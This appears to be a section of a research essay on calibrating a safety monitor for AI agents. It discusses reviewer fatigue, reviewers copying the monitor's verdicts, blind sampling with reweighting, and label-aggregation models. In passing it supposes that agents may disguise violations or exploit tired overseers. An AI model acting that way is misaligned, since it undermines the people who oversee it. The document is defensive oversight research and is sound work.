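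*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required box. It also notes that the evidence comes from single suggestions, whereas a reviewer of agents must follow a long run. Even a prompt that halved the deference rate in the running example, from 0.5 to 0.25, would leave the monitor's measured precision at 45%, well above the true 32%. Forcing functions may improve decisions, but they don't remove enough deference to make assisted labels safe for calibration.

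### Breaks, workload limits and feedback

Breaks restored detection in Mackworth's and Jenkins's experiments, but breast-screening readers found as many cancers late in long sessions as early on. A labelling team should therefore use planted cases to find out when its own reviewers' detection starts to fall, and set the daily cap below that point.

Turan's simulation shows how much a cap could help if fatigue is severe. In the running example, one reviewer who tires after 200 cases would catch 85 of the 140 flagged violations. Three reviewers with about 145 flags each would catch all 140, but only because the simulated reviewers make no mistakes when rested. A lighter workload might make reviewers less tempted to copy verdicts, but rest alone would not stop them from doing so.

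*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Switching between assisted and unassisted work is risky for calibration because people can keep a bias they learned from the AI after they stop using it. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people classified images of dark and light cells while a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. Once the AI was gone, people who had received no warning about its errors still misclassified 24% of those images, compared with 15% for people who had received a warning and 6% for people who had never had the AI.

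*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found a similar carry-over in one of its two data sets, but the bias faded in the other. Ideally, then, the people who label blind samples should not also work with the monitor's verdicts.

Feedback kept Mackworth's observers alert, but in visual search it made people even more reluctant to report rare targets. It may also reduce deference to AI. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) gave annotators an attention check with obviously wrong AI suggestions. They accepted 84% of the AI's suggestions in the document just before the check and 73% in the one just after. Those figures don't show whether the annotators rejected the right suggestions, so a team that gives feedback should track both misses and false alarms.

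### Two readers, with and without the verdict

A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of violations and correctly passes 99% of harmless transcripts, and a transcript counts as a violation only if both label it one. If neither sees the monitor's verdict, the monitor's measured sensitivity is 69%, close to the true 70%. Requiring both reviewers to agree misses 36% of violations, but it misses the same share of those the monitor flagged as of those it passed. It also removes nearly all the reviewers' false positives, which would distort measured sensitivity. Measured precision is too low, at 21%, so estimating precision still requires an adjudicator.

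If both reviewers see the verdict and each copies it half the time, the same rule gives a measured sensitivity of 95%, up from 79% with one such reviewer. The second reviewer makes the estimate worse because a violation the monitor passed is now labeled a violation only if both reviewers contradict the monitor.

### Separate streams for decisions and calibration

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by keeping two streams of reviews. In the decision stream, reviewers handle incidents with all the help available, including the monitor's verdict and highlighted commands. Their answers determine what happens to the agent, but the developer doesn't use them as ground truth when scoring the monitor. In the calibration stream, other people label a small random sample without seeing any verdict.

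AI assistance is often worth keeping for decisions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court documents with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. The gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from the wrong advice they followed.

The wording of a monitor's output may also matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the situation, their decisions stayed unbiased. By analogy, a monitor could report "deleted a branch on the shared server" rather than "violation".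 The reviewer would still know that something triggered an alert, so the labels would not be blind.

### Drawing and reweighting the blind sample

Suppose the developer can collect blind labels on 1,200 transcripts. A simple random sample would contain about 52 flagged transcripts, and the estimate of precision would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Sampling 200 flagged and 1,000 passed transcripts instead would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

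This sample over-represents flagged transcripts, so its raw totals are misleading. It would contain about 65 flagged violations and six passed ones, and the monitor would seem to catch 91% of violations. The developer corrects this by giving each transcript a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection:

*wᵢ* = 1 / *pᵢ*

estimated sensitivity = Σ *wᵢfᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢyᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that transcript *i* enters the sample. *fᵢ* is 1 if the monitor flagged it, *yᵢ* is 1 if the blind label is "violation", and each is 0 otherwise. Each flagged transcript has a weight of 434/200, or 2.17, and each passed one has a weight of 9,566/1,000, or 9.57. The weighted totals are about 140 violations that the monitor flagged and 60 that it passed, which gives the true sensitivity of 70%.

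Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that methods based on such samples need no assumptions about the AI's errors. But the researcher has to control how cases enter the sample, and the labels have to be right. One blind reviewer is not enough here, because a reviewer with 99% specificity would raise about ten false alarms among the 1,000 passed transcripts. Each false alarm would count almost ten times, and the measured sensitivity would drop to 45%.

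Two blind readers and an adjudicator would solve most of that problem. They would need about 2,445 readings, including about 45 to settle disagreements. At five minutes each, the readings would take 204 hours, compared with 36 hours to handle each of the 434 flags once. But the sample doesn't have to grow with traffic. With a million transcripts and 43,400 flags, handling each flag once would take about 3,600 hours, and the same blind sample would add only 6%.

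The developer can reduce the number of readings by sending a transcript to a second reader only if the first blind reader labels it a violation. This takes about 1,270 readings and still gives a sensitivity estimate of 70% if the second reader is right and the first reader's misses are unrelated to the monitor's. The precision estimate would be too low, at 26%.

Sensitivity is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way, because the estimate of missed violations depends on about six cases. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 3,300 passed transcripts. Concentrating on transcripts just below the threshold would barely help, since two-thirds of the missed violations in the example score below 0.4.

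The developer can also use old assisted labels. If reviewers had copied half the verdicts, their labels would give a violation rate of 3.46%, but comparing them with blind labels on a random sample would show that this is about 1.46 percentage points too high. With the best weighting, the old labels would reduce the variance of the estimated violation rate by about 31%, compared with about 20% for the monitor's verdicts.

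### Estimating the truth from several imperfect reviewers

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method meant to work without a trusted sample, by estimating the true labels and each labeller's error rates together. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of videos labelled for how engaged the viewer is, used this method. The procedure starts with the most likely label for each item, given everyone's answers, and calculates each person's error rates against those labels. It then revises the labels to give more reliable people more influence, and keeps recalculating the error rates and labels until the results settle.

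The method assumes that once the true answer is fixed, one reviewer's answer reveals nothing about another's. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) writes this out for two labellers, *A* and *B*:

P(*A*'s label and *B*'s label | truth) = P(*A*'s label | truth) × P(*B*'s label | truth)

Under this assumption, three reviewers are enough. Their answers can form eight patterns, which give seven independent proportions to estimate seven unknowns: each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different prevalences and the tests' error rates are the same in both. A developer might treat the monitor and a reviewer as the two tests, and coding and customer-service sessions as the two populations. But a reviewer who copies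 the monitor violates the independence assumption.

The table shows the results when three reviewers label all 10,000 transcripts in the example. Alone, each catches 80% of violations and correctly passes 99% of harmless transcripts. In the second row, each also copies half the automated verdicts, independently of the other reviewers.

| Reviewers | Estimated prevalence (true 2%) | Two of three label it a violation: estimated chance, real share | All three do: estimated chance, real share |
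|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 2.0% | 96%, 96% | Over 99.9%, over 99.9% |
| Saw the verdict | 3.7% | 99%, 31% | Over 99.9%, 74% |

The method recovers the truth when reviewers are blind to the verdict. Reviewers who have seen the verdict often agree because they copied it, but the method assumes that only the true answer makes them agree. When two reviewers copy the same mistake, it therefore treats their agreement as near-proof of a violation. The developer would estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 93% from the resulting labels.

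Adding more labellers may not fix this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that when judges' errors are correlated, methods that assume independence can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong, however many judges vote. It also gives an example with three judges in which such a method assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct error rates for each judge.

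A developer who recorded what reviewers saw has a partial remedy. Egami and Shin relax the independence assumption, requiring errors to be independent only among cases with the same observed features. In the example, the developer could fit the model separately to flagged and passed transcripts, which would recover the true precision of 32% and the 0.6% of passed transcripts that are violations. This works only because the simulated reviewers share mistakes solely because of the verdict, while real reviewers also share them because they find the same transcripts hard. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) notes that the independence assumption for human coders requires their errors not to depend on the content of the text. That seems unlikely to hold for violations that an agent has disguised.

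Researchers can sometimes detect correlated errors without knowing the correct labels. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) solves the equations for each trio among four labellers and treats disagreement between the solutions as a sign of correlated errors. But if all four reviewers copied the monitor equally often, every trio would give nearly the same wrong solution. Egami and Shin propose checking whether the model fits the answers of more than three labellers. That check would probably work here, because a model fitted to three reviewers predicts that four would split two against two on 92 of 10,000 transcripts, and the actual number would be about 139. However, the developer would need four labels on every transcript, and a blind sample would cost far less.

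### Replacing tired reviewers with a model

A model that judges each transcript in a fresh session has no time-on-task decline, and the developer can leave the monitor's verdict out of its prompt. The developer still needs to check the model's labels against independently established truth. A model with the example reviewer's error rates would produce the same measured sensitivity of 45%, and one that shared the monitor's blind spots could make the monitor look far better than it is. Balasubramanian and colleagues list shared training data, architectures and prompts among the reasons to expect model judges to fail together.

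A second model is more useful for finding cases to review than for deciding them. Suppose it reads all 9,566 transcripts that the monitor passed and marks 143 as suspicious, including 48 of the 60 missed violations. People then label those 143 blind, along with 1,000 chosen at random from the rest. The margin of error on the monitor's sensitivity falls from about 17 points to roughly 8. If the second model missed most of the same violations as the monitor, the margin would improve less, but the estimate would still be sound because people also label a random sample of the transcripts both models passed.

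*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* proposes having experts decide which facts matter and a model search the text for them. In monitoring, a reviewer could write down what the user had authorised, and a model could then list every action that went beyond that. Reviewers would spend their time on questions of consent, where classifiers do badly, but they would still have to check that the list was complete.

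### Proposals for overseeing agents

Mitchell and colleagues collect ideas for keeping human oversight of agents effective, but test none of them. Some have support from other settings. The experiments by Agudo and Buçinca at least partly support having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and airports have long used planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining. A developer could test this rule by applying it to a random half of its reviewers.

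Mitchell and colleagues' newest proposals are untested. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and another is to look for changes in an agent's writing style as its overseer tires. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. This might expose someone who clicks through a queue, but Beck and colleagues' timings suggest it could miss deference. Monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and people who know the measure can learn to satisfy it.

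Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Developers often train models on people's approvals, and tired overseers approve too easily. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to audit approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. A blind calibration stream could provide that measure.

Even good reviewers may be unable to keep up with the volume of work. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, oversight of systems with many agents can become saturated faster than people can intervene. A fixed blind sample would still measure the monitor's accuracy in such a system, but it would not give anyone more time to stop an agent.
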